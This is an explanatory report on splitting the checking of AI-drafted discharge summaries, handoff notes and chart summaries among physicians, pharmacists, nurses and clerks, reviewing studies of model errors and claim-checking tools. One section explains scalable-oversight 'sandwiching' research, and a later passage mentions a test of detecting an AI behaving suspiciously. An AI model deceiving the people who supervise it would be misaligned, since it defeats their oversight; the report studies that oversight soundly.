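# Dividing the checking of AI-written clinical summaries among nurses, pharmacists and less-expert reviewers

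## Clinical summaries, their errors and the idea of review by people who know less

A clinical summary is a short text drawn from a patient's record for someone who has no time to read the full record. Common kinds are discharge summaries, handoff notes and chart summaries. AI language models now draft all three, and in most hospitals one physician still reads the whole draft, corrects it and signs it. Hospitals could instead divide the check by role, with a pharmacist checking the medicines, a nurse checking the handoff content, and people with less training checking other parts with AI help. Whether that would catch more errors depends on what the summaries contain and how they go wrong.

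### What the summaries contain and who answers for them

A discharge summary is written at the end of a hospital stay. The US federal rule on hospital records, *42 CFR 482.24*, requires one that gives the outcome of the stay, where the patient went next (the "disposition") and the provisions for follow-up care. A good summary also has the main diagnosis, a problem list, the medicines, the test results and the "hospital course", a narrative of the stay. Record systems can fill in several of the lists from templates, but the narrative takes longer, especially when several physicians have cared for the patient in turn and the last one has to reconstruct what happened earlier. *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025) lists the readers as primary care physicians, clinicians in skilled nursing facilities, consulting physicians and,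 increasingly, patients. Few of these readers saw the stay, which makes it hard for them to notice mistakes in the summary.

Clinicians write a handoff note when a patient passes from one clinician or team to another, at a change of shift or a transfer. The note is short and gives the next team what it needs to know about how sick the patient is, what has to be done and what might go wrong overnight. Nurses and physicians each write handoffs for their own profession. Much of the handoff is spoken, and models can summarize that too. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* covers telephone calls in which physicians arranged to move patients with a severe type of heart attack to another hospital.

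A chart summary condenses earlier notes for a clinician who is about to see the patient. Software often produces it on request, so it has no human author and only the reader checks it. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* that the physician therefore has to verify the text and would be liable for acting on a mistake in it.

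A single physician reviews the summary for legal and practical reasons. Federal guidance lets a hospital delegate the writing of a discharge summary, for instance to a nurse practitioner, but inspectors still expect the physician responsible for the stay to co-sign it. This final signer takes responsibility for the whole text. He or she has usually followed the patient and so has the best chance of spotting a false sentence. The weakness of this arrangement is that the physician has limited time. Subramanian and Rosner discuss an experiment by Small and colleagues in which resident physicians had ten minutes to review an unfamiliar patient's record and three minutes to edit the hospital course. Invented statements remained in the model-written drafts after the editing.

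### Three kinds of failure

A claim is one statement in a summary that a reader can check by itself, such as "spironolactone was stopped". It can fail because the record contradicts it or because the record contains nothing to support it. An omission is a missing fact that matters to the next reader, so there is no claim to check. A review of the field, *Large language models in healthcare*, calls roughly these three failures intrinsic hallucination, extrinsic hallucination and clinically consequential omission, and also lists misattribution.

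Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, had two models summarize 100 emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco. Reviewers classed a false statement as an inaccuracy if the original note contained the correct value, and as a hallucination if it did not. One summary reported a positive result on a bedside test for dizziness when the note recorded a negative one. Another said the patient would follow up with rheumatology and neurology, which was not in the note. A third left out a concern about a Tylenol overdose.

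Reviewers have to check for each of these failures differently. To catch a contradiction, a reviewer compares the summary with the relevant passage in the record. To establish that a claim has no support, the reviewer has to search the whole record and find none. No sentence in the summary points to an omission, so the reviewer must read the record and judge what the next clinician will need, which takes clinical knowledge. Before discussion, even trained physicians in the emergency study agreed slightly less often about omissions (91.9%) than about inaccuracies (95.8%).

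The standard so far has been faithfulness, meaning that the summary agrees with the record. A faithful summary can still be clinically wrong. For example, it might repeat an admission note's entry for a blood-pressure tablet that the patient stopped taking months ago. Comparing the summary with that note will not reveal the error, so someone has to ask the patient or the pharmacy.

The opposite case occurred in the heart-attack calls. A referring physician mentioned an altered mental state and a history of cirrhosis, and the model wrote "hepatic encephalopathy", a brain disturbance caused by liver disease. The diagnosis may well have been right, but the raters labelled it a hallucination because nobody on the call had said it. They also found that the summaries listed several medicines as administered when the physician had said only that they were being considered or were ready to give.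 Someone with no view on whether the drug was appropriate could catch this second error by checking the call.

### How often the drafts fail

Williams and a different group of UCSF colleagues compared model-written and physician-written narratives in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025). They took 100 random hospital stays of three to six days from 2019 to 2022 and had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, write a narrative from the notes of each. Twenty-two attending physicians judged both versions without knowing which was which. Fourteen were hospitalists, who specialize in inpatient care. For each pair, two of them checked both texts for errors against the full notes. The other eight, primary care and nursing-facility physicians who routinely receive such summaries, scored overall quality.

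| Average | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per narrative | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| of which omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| of which inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| of which hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Potential harm per error (0 to 7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Potential harm of the whole narrative (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

On the harm scale, 1 stands for distress or inconvenience, 4 for potential permanent harm and 7 for potential death. A single error by the model was about as dangerous as one by a physician. The model made more errors, which may be why its narratives had a higher average harm score, although both averages were below 1. Eleven errors scored 4 or more, six by the model and five by physicians, and ten of the eleven were omissions. Reviewers rated the two sets of narratives about equal in quality, at 3.67 and 3.77 out of 5.

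Surprisingly, physicians appear to hallucinate as much as the model does, and the difference between them is within chance. Some of the physicians' apparent hallucinations may be true statements, because a physician writing at discharge knows things that no earlier note records, and a test of faithfulness to the notes counts these as errors.

GPT-4 Turbo dates from late 2023, and much stronger models have followed. The hospital stays were also short and came from one service at one hospital, and the researchers excluded patients with very long records. The error counts are therefore a poor guide to how many errors a current product would make. The finding that omissions were prominent among the errors has held up better.

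Kahl and colleagues found the same emphasis in a tool built into the record system at UC San Diego. Ten emergency and primary care physicians tried it on recent patient records in August and September 2024 and left written comments on 147 chart summaries. Missing information came up 46 times and hallucinated or erroneous information 5 times, while 71 comments were favorable. One physician complained that a summary had dropped a patient's work-up for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes the tool had summarized contained it. Another found that a cardiologist's "severe" narrowing of a heart valve had become "moderate". (The paper's discussion has the two words the other way round.)

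These are counts of what physicians chose to mention, not error rates. The tool ran on the original GPT-4 of March 2023, which could handle only 8,192 tokens, or word fragments, at once, so some facts were missing because the model never received the notes containing them. But Kahl and colleagues point out that missing information is harder to detect than invented information, in which case 46 is probably too low.

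Errors in a newer model's drafts followed a similar order. Stanford University (2026) reported on an AI agent that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft hospital courses on a working ward in 2025. Physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts and noted omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They saw no potential for harm in 88. Most of the feedback concerned drafts that the physicians had already chosen to use, which probably makes the tool look better than it is.

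The comparison with human authors has since moved further in AI's favour. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study of 1,294 hospital stays, half with a summary by GPT-4o mini and half with the clinician's original. Twelve doctors, who did not know whether AI or a clinician had written each summary, would have approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 26.2% of the AI drafts scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians'. This is the reverse of UCSF's result on harm. Clinicians had helped to design the London prompt, and the human summaries there were a weak standard for comparison. An AI draft can meet that standard and still need checking, as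 about a quarter of these did.

Invented statements may be more common than physicians' comments suggest. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an evaluation of chart summaries from the record-system vendor Epic in seven hospitals. The researchers built an automated detector that split 671 summaries into 40,452 small factual units and flagged 11.79% of them as hallucinated. They checked the detector against physicians on only 295 units, all from five summaries, and it agreed with the physicians on 96.95% of them. If every disagreement was a false alarm, and the same rate held throughout, about a quarter of the flags would be wrong. That would still leave thousands of unsupported statements, far more than the few complaints in San Diego suggest. The gap may be partly due to different tools and definitions, and partly to busy readers not looking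 up every statement.

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a pediatric emergency department, where doctors edited 48 of 58 AI drafts before signing. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but caught only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. An invented event probably stands out to a doctor who has just seen the child, while a wrong expansion reads like ordinary medical prose. The trial was small, and raters found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any final record, so it gives no reason to think that physician review is failing badly. But it does suggest that a careful reader can be good at catching one kind of error and poor at catching another, and that a second reader with different habits might catch some of what the first misses.

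### Splitting the judgment

Task decomposition means splitting a hard judgment into smaller, easier ones. For example, deciding whether a summary is safe to send involves smaller questions such as "Does the record show that spironolactone was stopped?", which a reviewer can answer without knowing why the patient was taking the drug. A hospital can then give each question to whoever is best placed to answer it. A narrow reviewer is someone who checks only part of a summary in this way, because of their role or limited expertise.

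Dividing the check gives each part of the summary more attention, which helps as much as the reviewers' knowledge does. A pharmacist who reads only the medicines can spend more time on them than a reviewer who has three minutes for the whole summary. Using small questions also makes the review easier to trace, since each answer can cite a passage in the record and a supervisor can see which questions nobody answered.

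Splitting a summary into claims and checking each one separately can miss two kinds of error. The first is omission. A list of claims taken from the summary can't include what the summary left out, so someone has to make a second list from the patient's record. The second is a conflict between sections, which shows only when they are read together. Suppose the medication list has warfarin, a blood thinner, as stopped, but the follow-up plan includes regular warfarin blood tests. The pharmacist may find the list plausible and the nurse may find the plan plausible, and neither sees the conflict. A physician who reads the whole summary has at least a chance of noticing it.

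### Sandwiching

Even when the work is split, a reviewer may meet a claim that he or she does not understand. AI safety researchers have studied the general problem of how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to study it with existing models, and her leading example was medical advice. GPT-3, a language model of the time, had learned from a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies. Cotra thought it could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook, but by default it tended to imitate them. She asked how people who understand less medicine than the model could get its best advice and know that they had got it.

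"Sandwiching" is her name for an experiment that places the model between two groups of people. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define the three parties:

- The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but lack some skill or knowledge that it requires.
- The model has most or all of what the task requires, but does not reliably apply it.
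- The experts can do the task and judge it. They stay out until the end, when they score the result.

The non-experts may question the model however they like, but they may not get any help from the experts, including written material. In the medical version, non-clinicians try to make a model give only appropriate advice, and they cannot consult a clinician or the medical literature. They might ask the same question in many ways and keep only the answers that stay the same and come with consistent, reasonable-sounding evidence. Bowman and colleagues warn that this is not guaranteed to work. In the seven-hospital evaluation that Yesil Science describes, only 37.9% of regenerated pairs of chart summaries had the same meaning. Requiring consistency would therefore discard a good deal of text, some of which may be faithful and differ only in the facts it includes.

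When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts score their work, and the researchers revise the method and try again. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, without expert scores to correct it. Bowman and colleagues began with multiple-choice questions, on which people using an unreliable chatbot scored higher than either the chatbot alone or people working unaided. Cotra expected that harder tasks would need a combination of methods: models that help people judge, explanations in simpler terms, better training for the people, and splitting the problem among many of them, which is called task decomposition.

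A hospital could run such an experiment on its summaries, with narrow reviewers as the non-experts and physicians as the scorers. Its situation would differ from the original experiment, mostly in ways that make review easier. A pharmacist may well know more about the medicines than the final signer does, and is a non-expert only for the rest of the text. A nurse who is unsure can telephone the physician. Most importantly, narrow reviewers are allowed to open the record, whereas Cotra's non-clinicians are not allowed to open a textbook, so the reviewers can answer many questions of faithfulness by looking there. The original difficulty returns with omissions and clinical correctness, where reviewers may have to rely on a model whose answer they cannot check. The question is therefore which parts of a summary someone other than a physician can verify, and with what help.

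## Dividing a summary into claims and choosing a reviewer for each

To divide the checking of a summary, a hospital first has to break the text into claims. For each claim, it identifies the source that would confirm or refute it, such as a laboratory result or the nurse who was at the bedside. It then determines what knowledge, access and authority a person needs to check the claim against that source. The hospital has to split the text carefully, because a bad split can hide an error or create a new one.

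### Writing claims that can stand alone

Most sentences in a summary hold several claims, and some of them can be true while others are false. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) splits sentences so that each claim has one entity (such as a drug), one attribute, one value and one time. Under this rule, "Spironolactone 25 mg and furosemide 40 mg daily from Monday" becomes two claims. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) instructs a model to write claims that make sense by themselves, and to use the date of the note to replace words like "yesterday" with a real date. A reviewer who sees only "It was stopped yesterday" can't check the claim without knowing what was stopped and when the note was written.

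In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tested whether smaller units are easier to judge. They took two hospital-course narratives for each of 100 intensive care patients, one written by a clinician and one by a model, and split each narrative both into sentences and into single claims. Three clinicians labelled every sentence and claim as supported by the patient's notes, not supported, or not addressed. No single label fits a sentence that is only partly right. The three agreed on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences in the model-written narratives, and on 73.3% of claims and 66.6% of sentences in the clinician-written ones.

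Splitting summaries into claims helped less with the difficult cases. Among claims in the model's text that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported", agreement was only 34.0%. The figure was bound to be low because choosing those claims selects for disagreement, but it suggests that clinicians agree much more readily that a claim is right than that it is wrong.

The labelling took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. At that rate, one person would need half an hour to check a summary with twelve claims. These clinicians had to search the notes of patients they did not know, so a pharmacist with the medication record open would be quicker. Even so, several people would probably have to share the work.

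Software or a hurried person can also split a sentence wrongly. One of the model's sentences listed several tests, including an echocardiogram, and then several conditions the tests had not found, including an infection around the eye. The software turned this into the claim that the echocardiogram showed no sign of the eye infection. An echocardiogram is an ultrasound of the heart, so the claim makes no sense, but a reviewer without clinical training might spend time looking for the claim in the record.

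A summary can also be split too finely. Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedSNIP* that if "A because B" becomes two claims, both may be plausible while the link between them is false. In an example from VeriFact, the summary's claim was that a patient was intubated because of worsening septic shock, but according to the notes the intubation was for procedures. The error was visible because the claim had been kept whole. If it had been split into two claims, that the patient had septic shock and that the patient was intubated, both would probably have passed.

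Iqbal and colleagues recommend not splitting up lists that only make sense as a set, causal or conditional chains, or conclusions and the findings behind them. They separate distinct facts about the same subject, because a false detail is easy to overlook among true ones. To test this, they regrouped 5,755 small claims from answers to medical questions into 2,524 larger ones and had six AI models look for the false ones. All six did better with the groups made by people than with the small claims. The strongest, GPT-5.4, improved from 0.32 to 0.43 on a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. When software did the grouping, however, four of the six did worse than with the small claims. People may not behave like these models, but a less expert reviewer may well struggle too with a long claim that an expert handles easily.

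Plans have to be reworded as claims before anyone can check them. "Restart spironolactone" is an instruction, so it can't be true or false. A reviewer can check "The discharge plan is to restart spironolactone after a potassium test" by comparing it with the plan. The claim has to include the potassium test, since restarting the drug without one might be dangerous.

### Finding the source and what the check requires

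The right source for checking a claim depends on exactly what the claim says. A reviewer should check a drug taken at home with the patient or the pharmacy, a dose given on the ward against the administration record, and a drug to take after discharge against the discharge prescription. Negative claims are harder to check because no single passage can confirm them. *VERGE* (2026) describes a system that looks for symptoms of bowel cancer in clinical notes. The system does not automatically accept a "no", because a lack of evidence for a symptom does not prove that the patient didn't have it. Likewise, a reviewer can confirm "no falls during the stay" only by reading all the nursing notes or asking the nurses.

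Sometimes a person is the only source for a claim in a summary. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, had a model split 200 physician-written discharge summaries into 33,522 facts and look for each one in the earlier notes. The model found support for only 18.8%. The rest may have come from conversations, decisions on the day of discharge or the physician's own reasoning. The true share with support is probably much higher, because the summaries came from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records that, as Chung and colleagues point out, has no notes from ordinary wards or outpatient clinics. But some facts will be missing from any record. A reviewer who can't find such a fact should ask the person who would know before calling it an error. This matters most for what a physician adds to an AI draft, since the additions often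 weren't in the notes.

Once the hospital knows the source for a claim, it can ask who is able to use that source. A community pharmacist may know which drugs the patient has been collecting but have no access to the hospital record. A ward clerk can confirm a date in the appointment system but has no authority to decide that three weeks is too long to wait. A hospital pharmacist may recognize a wrong dose but still need the prescriber to change it. Every reviewer therefore needs someone to refer problems to when they can't resolve them.

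### Three reasons to choose someone other than a physician

One reason to have someone other than the final signer check a claim is that the other person knows more. A pharmacist checking a dose for a patient with failing kidneys can tell whether the dose is right, as well as whether it matches the prescription. The final signer may only be able to tell whether it matches.

A reviewer may also be suited to checking a claim because they saw what happened. A nurse who has helped a patient to the bathroom all week knows how well the patient walks. Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, observe that one clinician often has to compile the summary, although a whole team delivers the care and no one member can easily see all of it. Hospital staff interviewed for *Design of an orthopaedic-specific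 discharge summary* made the same complaint and asked for input from nurses and allied health staff. For example, one said that the next clinician to see a hip-fracture patient needs to know whether the patient was independent before the injury and whether they came from home or a care facility.

AI drafts can make this problem worse. Carenzo and colleagues left some nursing notes out of the model's input because the project's physicians thought them less useful for a discharge summary. If a change in mobility appeared only in those notes, the draft would not mention it. Checking the draft against the model's input would not reveal the omission, but a nurse who knew the patient might notice it at once.

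The remaining reason is that someone who knows less than the physician can still compare a claim with a source. A pharmacy technician, student or clerk can confirm that the potassium value in the summary matches the laboratory results without knowing what potassium does, and their time is cheaper or easier to find.

Only this last kind of review resembles sandwiching. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the non-experts in sandwiching as people who can't do the task or oversee the model without assistance. The pharmacist can check a dose without such help, and the nurse who watched the patient walk has evidence that the model never received. The clerk can also match two numbers unaided, so the clerk's review closely resembles sandwiching only when the clerk needs a model to find the right passage or explain what it means.

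The difference limits what a trial of role-based review can prove. If pharmacists and nurses together caught more errors than a lone physician, that would be a good reason to use them, but it would mostly show that people are good at checking what they know or have seen, or that more reviewers have more time. It would not show that people can supervise a model that knows more than they do, or justify giving the same work to clerks with AI help. Poor results from the clerks, in turn, would not be an argument against using pharmacists. A trial should therefore report the results for each reason separately. For the clerks, it also needs the comparison that Bowman and colleagues build into sandwiching, in which experts carefully supervise the same work, to show how much worse the checking is without expertise.

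### Dividing by section, by type of claim or by risk

The easiest way to divide a summary is by section, because the headings are already there and each reviewer knows which part to check. Sections also differ in how often they contain errors. Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, asked 31 clinicians in and around Ghent to judge 30 summaries item by item. The summaries were based on real letters that the researchers had altered to protect patients.

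| Section | Judged correct and complete | Missing information | Invented information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical history | 83.7% | 12.6% | 1.9% |
| Hospital course | 81.1% | 12.8% | 1.7% |
| Follow-up | 80.0% | 11.2% | 5.2% |
| Investigations | 74.1% | 22.9% | 0.9% |
| Conclusion | 68.4% | 25.9% | 1.2% |
| Medication | 67.8% | 18.1% | 7.8% |

The medication section did worst, and most of its "invented" information concerned whether a drug had been started, stopped or changed. Pharmacists deal with this question every day, which is a reason to give them the section. But the clinicians also agreed with each other least about medication, partly because the instructions were vague and they had different ideas of what "show temporary medication" meant. A specialist reviewer would have the same trouble, so the hospital has to write clear questions as well as choose the right person.

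Another weakness is that sections mix different kinds of claim. The narrative of the stay mentions drugs, and the follow-up section may contain a change of dose. If the hospital divides by type of claim instead, the pharmacist gets every statement about a drug, wherever it appears, and the clerk gets every appointment. Each reviewer can then use one skill to check claims against one source. This should help catch some common errors. In the emergency summaries studied by Williams and colleagues, GPT-4 invented specialist follow-up 11 times, and someone with the appointment system open could probably have caught most of these.

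Dividing claims by type means that someone must sort them and that reviewers see them out of context. Iqbal and colleagues judged each of their 2,524 groups of claims twice, once as a general medical statement and once for the specific patient. The two verdicts differed in 124 cases, or 4.9%. A drug can be a standard treatment for heart failure but unsuitable for a patient with kidney disease, so reviewers should get a few lines about the patient along with the claims.

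Dividing by risk means checking most carefully the claims that could do the most harm. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe software that lets a hospital set the largest share of omissions it is willing to miss, then flags enough of the record to stay below that limit. They suggest a stricter limit where a missed omission could do serious harm, as in discharge medication plans. But stricter limits leave more text to check. On one hospital's discharge summaries, a 15% limit flagged an average of 236 sentences per stay, about two thirds of the source text, which is more than a hospital's staff could check for every kind of content.

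The claims that are most often wrong may not be the ones where an error is most dangerous. Williams and colleagues found only three errors by GPT-4 that could cause permanent harm or worse, and none was an invented appointment. One summary attributed a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke when the diagnosis was migraine, another left out that the emergency team had activated the stroke protocol, and a third left out a measurement of eye pressure. The drawback of dividing claims by risk is that a clinician has to judge the danger before anyone knows which claims are wrong.

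These methods should probably be combined. The type of claim is the best guide to who should check it, and the risk is the best guide to how thoroughly to check it and whether two people should do so. Dividing the summary by section is a reasonable start for a hospital that can't sort claims.

### Twelve claims about one patient

An invented patient, a 74-year-old woman with heart failure, received high doses of furosemide in hospital. Furosemide is a diuretic that removes excess fluid through the kidneys. She developed a kidney injury during the stay, and her blood creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, rose. She had also been taking spironolactone, a heart failure drug that can raise potassium to dangerous levels when the kidneys are working poorly. The model's draft of her discharge summary contains twelve claims.

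| Claim | Source | Reviewer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| She came in with worsening heart failure | Admission note, examination, chest X-ray | Physician | Has to weigh the findings together |
| Her heart pumps out 35% of its blood with each beat | Echocardiogram report | Medical student | Can compare one number |
| Creatinine rose from 1.1 to 2.3 mg/dL by day 3 | Laboratory results | Medical student | Can compare numbers and dates |
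| The diuretic caused the kidney injury | Progress notes, fluid charts and results, in order of time | Physician | Has to rule out other causes |
| Spironolactone was stopped on day 3 | Administration record | Pharmacy technician | Can compare a drug and a date |
| It was stopped because potassium had reached 5.9 mmol/L | Laboratory results, prescriber's note | Pharmacist | Knows more about the drug's effects |
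| Spironolactone is to restart after a potassium test | Discharge plan | Pharmacist | Knows more about when the drug is safe |
| She goes home on furosemide 40 mg once a day | Discharge prescription, list of medicines taken at home | Pharmacist | Knows more about the dose |
| She weighed 68 kg at discharge | Weight chart | Ward clerk | Can compare one number |
| She walked unaided before admission and now needs a frame | Bedside nurse, physiotherapy note, patient or family | Nurse | Saw her walk |
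| Her daughter has learned to weigh her every morning | Nurse who taught the daughter | Nurse | Was there |
| A heart failure clinic visit is booked for March 14 | Appointment system | Ward clerk | Can compare a date and a clinic |

The physician keeps only the two hardest of the twelve claims. Five claims that need only simple comparisons go to reviewers who know less than the physician. The other five go to people who know more than the physician or were present for the events described.

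Some reviewers can't fully check their claims alone. The nurse has seen the patient use a walking frame but didn't see her before admission, so has to ask the family how she walked then. This is still one claim, because the next clinician needs to know about the change. The pharmacist needs the creatinine results, which a student is checking, to judge the spironolactone claims. The clerk can confirm the March 14 clinic visit without knowing whether that is soon enough.

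### Judgments that resist division

A diagnosis rests on a pattern of findings, so it can be wrong even if every finding is correct. The student could confirm this patient's test results without being able to judge whether heart failure explains them, so someone who can judge this has to review the results together.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested giving people without special training a question in parts. The model GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones, passed those it had low confidence in to people recruited online, and combined all the answers. The experiment used questions on which the model had been least confident. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on looking up facts, by 18 on very hard academic questions and by 25 on questions about long texts. It fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level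 science and didn't change on detecting deception.

The failure on deception is the most relevant to clinical summaries. People were supposed to judge whether an AI in a conversation was behaving suspiciously, but the model's smaller questions were all about the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, rather than the AI's behavior. A list of claims can fail in the same way. If every claim is about a finding, a date or a dose, the reviewers may check them all correctly without anyone asking whether the diagnosis makes sense.

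The experiment shows that dividing a question can make the answer worse, but its exact figures deserve little weight because it used only 191 questions from eight datasets. People may have contributed little to the gain on long texts, where they received just 0.5% of the smaller questions. They were also strangers recruited online, so the results may not apply to pharmacists or nurses.

A judgment can still be worth dividing even if it can't be divided completely. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which is about supervising AI research, argues that splitting is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, even if experts still disagree about some of the parts. For example, it is hard to judge whether the diuretic caused this patient's kidney injury, but a student could look up whether the dose went up before the creatinine rose, whether her blood pressure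 had been low, and whether the creatinine fell after the dose was cut. The physician would still have to decide, but with the evidence already collected.

The order of events in a causal story can also mislead, even when each event is true. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had a model reorder the events in 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes so that they implied a false story. When GPT-4o mini checked one fact at a time, it scored 50.45 at telling the true summaries from the false ones, where 50 is chance. When it judged the whole text at once, it scored 64.23. That is still poor, and a current model would probably do better. Checking one fact at a time has a deeper problem, because it doesn't take the order of events into account.

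Zheng and colleagues improved on existing fact-by-fact methods by also checking the order of events. A hospital can do something similar by dating every claim and asking one person to read the claims in date order. If this patient's creatinine had started to rise before she received any furosemide, the summary's explanation would be in doubt, even if each of its facts were correct.

Deciding what a summary should include is perhaps the hardest judgment to delegate. The clinicians in Ghent agreed little about whether information was missing, scoring 0.198 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed only slightly more about other kinds of error. Writers and readers also have different priorities. In *What constitutes a high quality discharge summary?*, 39% of general practitioners ranked changes to medication as the most important content,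 compared with 12% of junior hospital doctors. Primary care physicians interviewed for *Primary Care Physicians’ Perspectives on High-Quality Discharge Summaries* felt that hospital doctors often wrote from their own point of view, and wished they would "imagine you're me!" A hospital reviewer may therefore approve a summary that omits something its reader would want included.

One partial solution is for experts to choose the important facts and for other people to check whether the summary includes them. For *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians named three key facts for each of 30 patients, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up appointment, and the summaries were judged against those facts. This works for any patient, but a clinician has to read each record first.

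Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, wrote one template for what a summary of any heart failure patient's history must include, and had a model fill it in with references to the source notes. Eight physicians answered questions about patients with similar accuracy with the summaries (86.7%) and without them (88.1%). A clerk could use such a template to check whether a summary includes the patient's weight without knowing why weight matters. But the template might not cover whether a patient can still climb her stairs, and a nurse who knows her would have to add that.

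## AI help for checking claims and finding omissions

A reviewer with a list of a summary's claims still has to find the evidence for each one, and the list doesn't show what the summary left out. AI can link each claim to its source, label the claim supported or unsupported after comparing it with the record, or list important facts from the record for the reviewer to look for in the summary. Labels save more work than links, but the reviewer has to trust the model more. Only the list of facts helps the reviewer find omissions, because it starts from the record instead of the summary.

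### Links from claims to sources

Software can link statements to their source notes while it writes the summary. The workflow in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* starts with a draft based on the admission note and the last progress note. The model then reads the remaining notes in date order, adds what seems important and tags each new statement with the number of the note it came from. In a final pass, the model looks for unsupported statements, and software turns the tags into links to the notes.

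Each link leads to a whole note, so the reviewer still has to find the right sentence and judge whether it supports the claim. For the heart failure patient described earlier, a technician checking "Spironolactone was stopped on day 3" would open the linked entry and compare its drug and date with the claim, without having to search through several days of records.

Verma and colleagues tested heart failure summaries that came with references of this kind. The eight physicians each reviewed the same eight patients and answered 19 questions about each patient's history. For some patients they had only the record, and for others they also had a model-written summary that listed the source notes and their dates at the bottom. The researchers alternated the two conditions because physicians get faster with practice. The physicians' average time fell from 12.50 minutes on their first patient to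 8.57 on their last.

Physicians averaged 9.45 minutes with the summary and 10.30 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). Their accuracy barely differed. Those who used the summary for more questions finished faster and were no less accurate, but they chose when to use it and may have done so for the easier questions. Physicians answered 82.7% of questions about valve disease from the summary alone, but only 51.7% of those about diuretic doses and 27.6% of those about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drug.

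The experiment provides little evidence about the links themselves. It compared a summary plus the record with the record alone, so any effect of the links can't be separated from the effect of the summary. The questions were also about the patient, not whether the summary was right. Physicians said they valued the references, but some disliked scrolling to the bottom to find them and asked for the source to appear when they pointed at a statement. With a summary, they answered 69.5% of all questions without going back to the record. Links only help reviewers who open them, so a hospital that relies on links should probably ask reviewers to note what they found in the source.

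A link can mislead even a reviewer who opens it. Suppose a draft says that spironolactone continued throughout the stay and links to a note from day 2, when the patient was still taking it. The note matches the claim, but clinicians stopped the drug the next day. The reviewer needs the latest entry as well as the linked one for anything that can change during a stay.

### Verdicts on each claim

VeriFact, the system that Chung and colleagues built at Stanford, goes further and gives a verdict on each claim. It works in four steps:

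1. A model splits the summary into claims and splits the patient's earlier notes into facts in the same way.
2. For each claim, search software retrieves the facts that are closest to it in meaning or wording. The best versions retrieved 50.
3. A judge model reads the claim beside these facts, along with the type, author's role and date of each source note. It labels the claim "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed".
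4. The model writes a reason for each label, and a score sheet shows the totals.

In one example, VeriFact checked a summary for a man who had been in hospital with an infected bile duct, and labelled 27 of its 30 claims as supported. It found no mention in the notes of the vomiting that the summary reported. It also rejected a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, because the retrieved facts described extensive heart problems but not cardiomyopathy. A clerk could search the notes for vomiting, but someone with clinical knowledge would have to decide whether "cardiomyopathy" was a fair description.

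The published version of the study appeared in *NEJM AI*. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports the study's headline result as 93.2% agreement with clinicians, compared with 88.5% agreement among the clinicians themselves. The two figures measure different things, so they don't by themselves show that VeriFact is better than a clinician. The clinicians' figure measures agreement between individuals, while VeriFact's measures agreement with a majority vote of three clinicians, with extra reviewers settling cases where all three differed. A majority vote removes some individual slips, so it is usually easier to match than a single colleague's opinion.

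The comparison also depends on the unit of text. In the preprint, VeriFact's best result was 92.7% for whole sentences. For single claims, which a divided review would use, its best was 88.8%, about level with the clinicians' 88.5%.

Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how many errors a checker catches. Most claims in the model-written summaries were supported, so a checker that approved everything would score well. In the bile duct example, it would match VeriFact's verdicts 90% of the time. The standard is least reliable for errors, because the clinicians seldom agreed on which claims were unsupported.

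VeriFact was poor at distinguishing "not supported" from "not addressed", which a reviewer has to handle differently. Even when Chung and colleagues merged the two labels, VeriFact agreed with clinicians on only 79.2% of claims from physician-written summaries, which contained facts missing from the available notes. The researchers expect agreement on AI drafts to fall towards that level once physicians add to the drafts. A hospital should therefore run this kind of check before the physician edits the draft, and have a person confirm what the physician adds.

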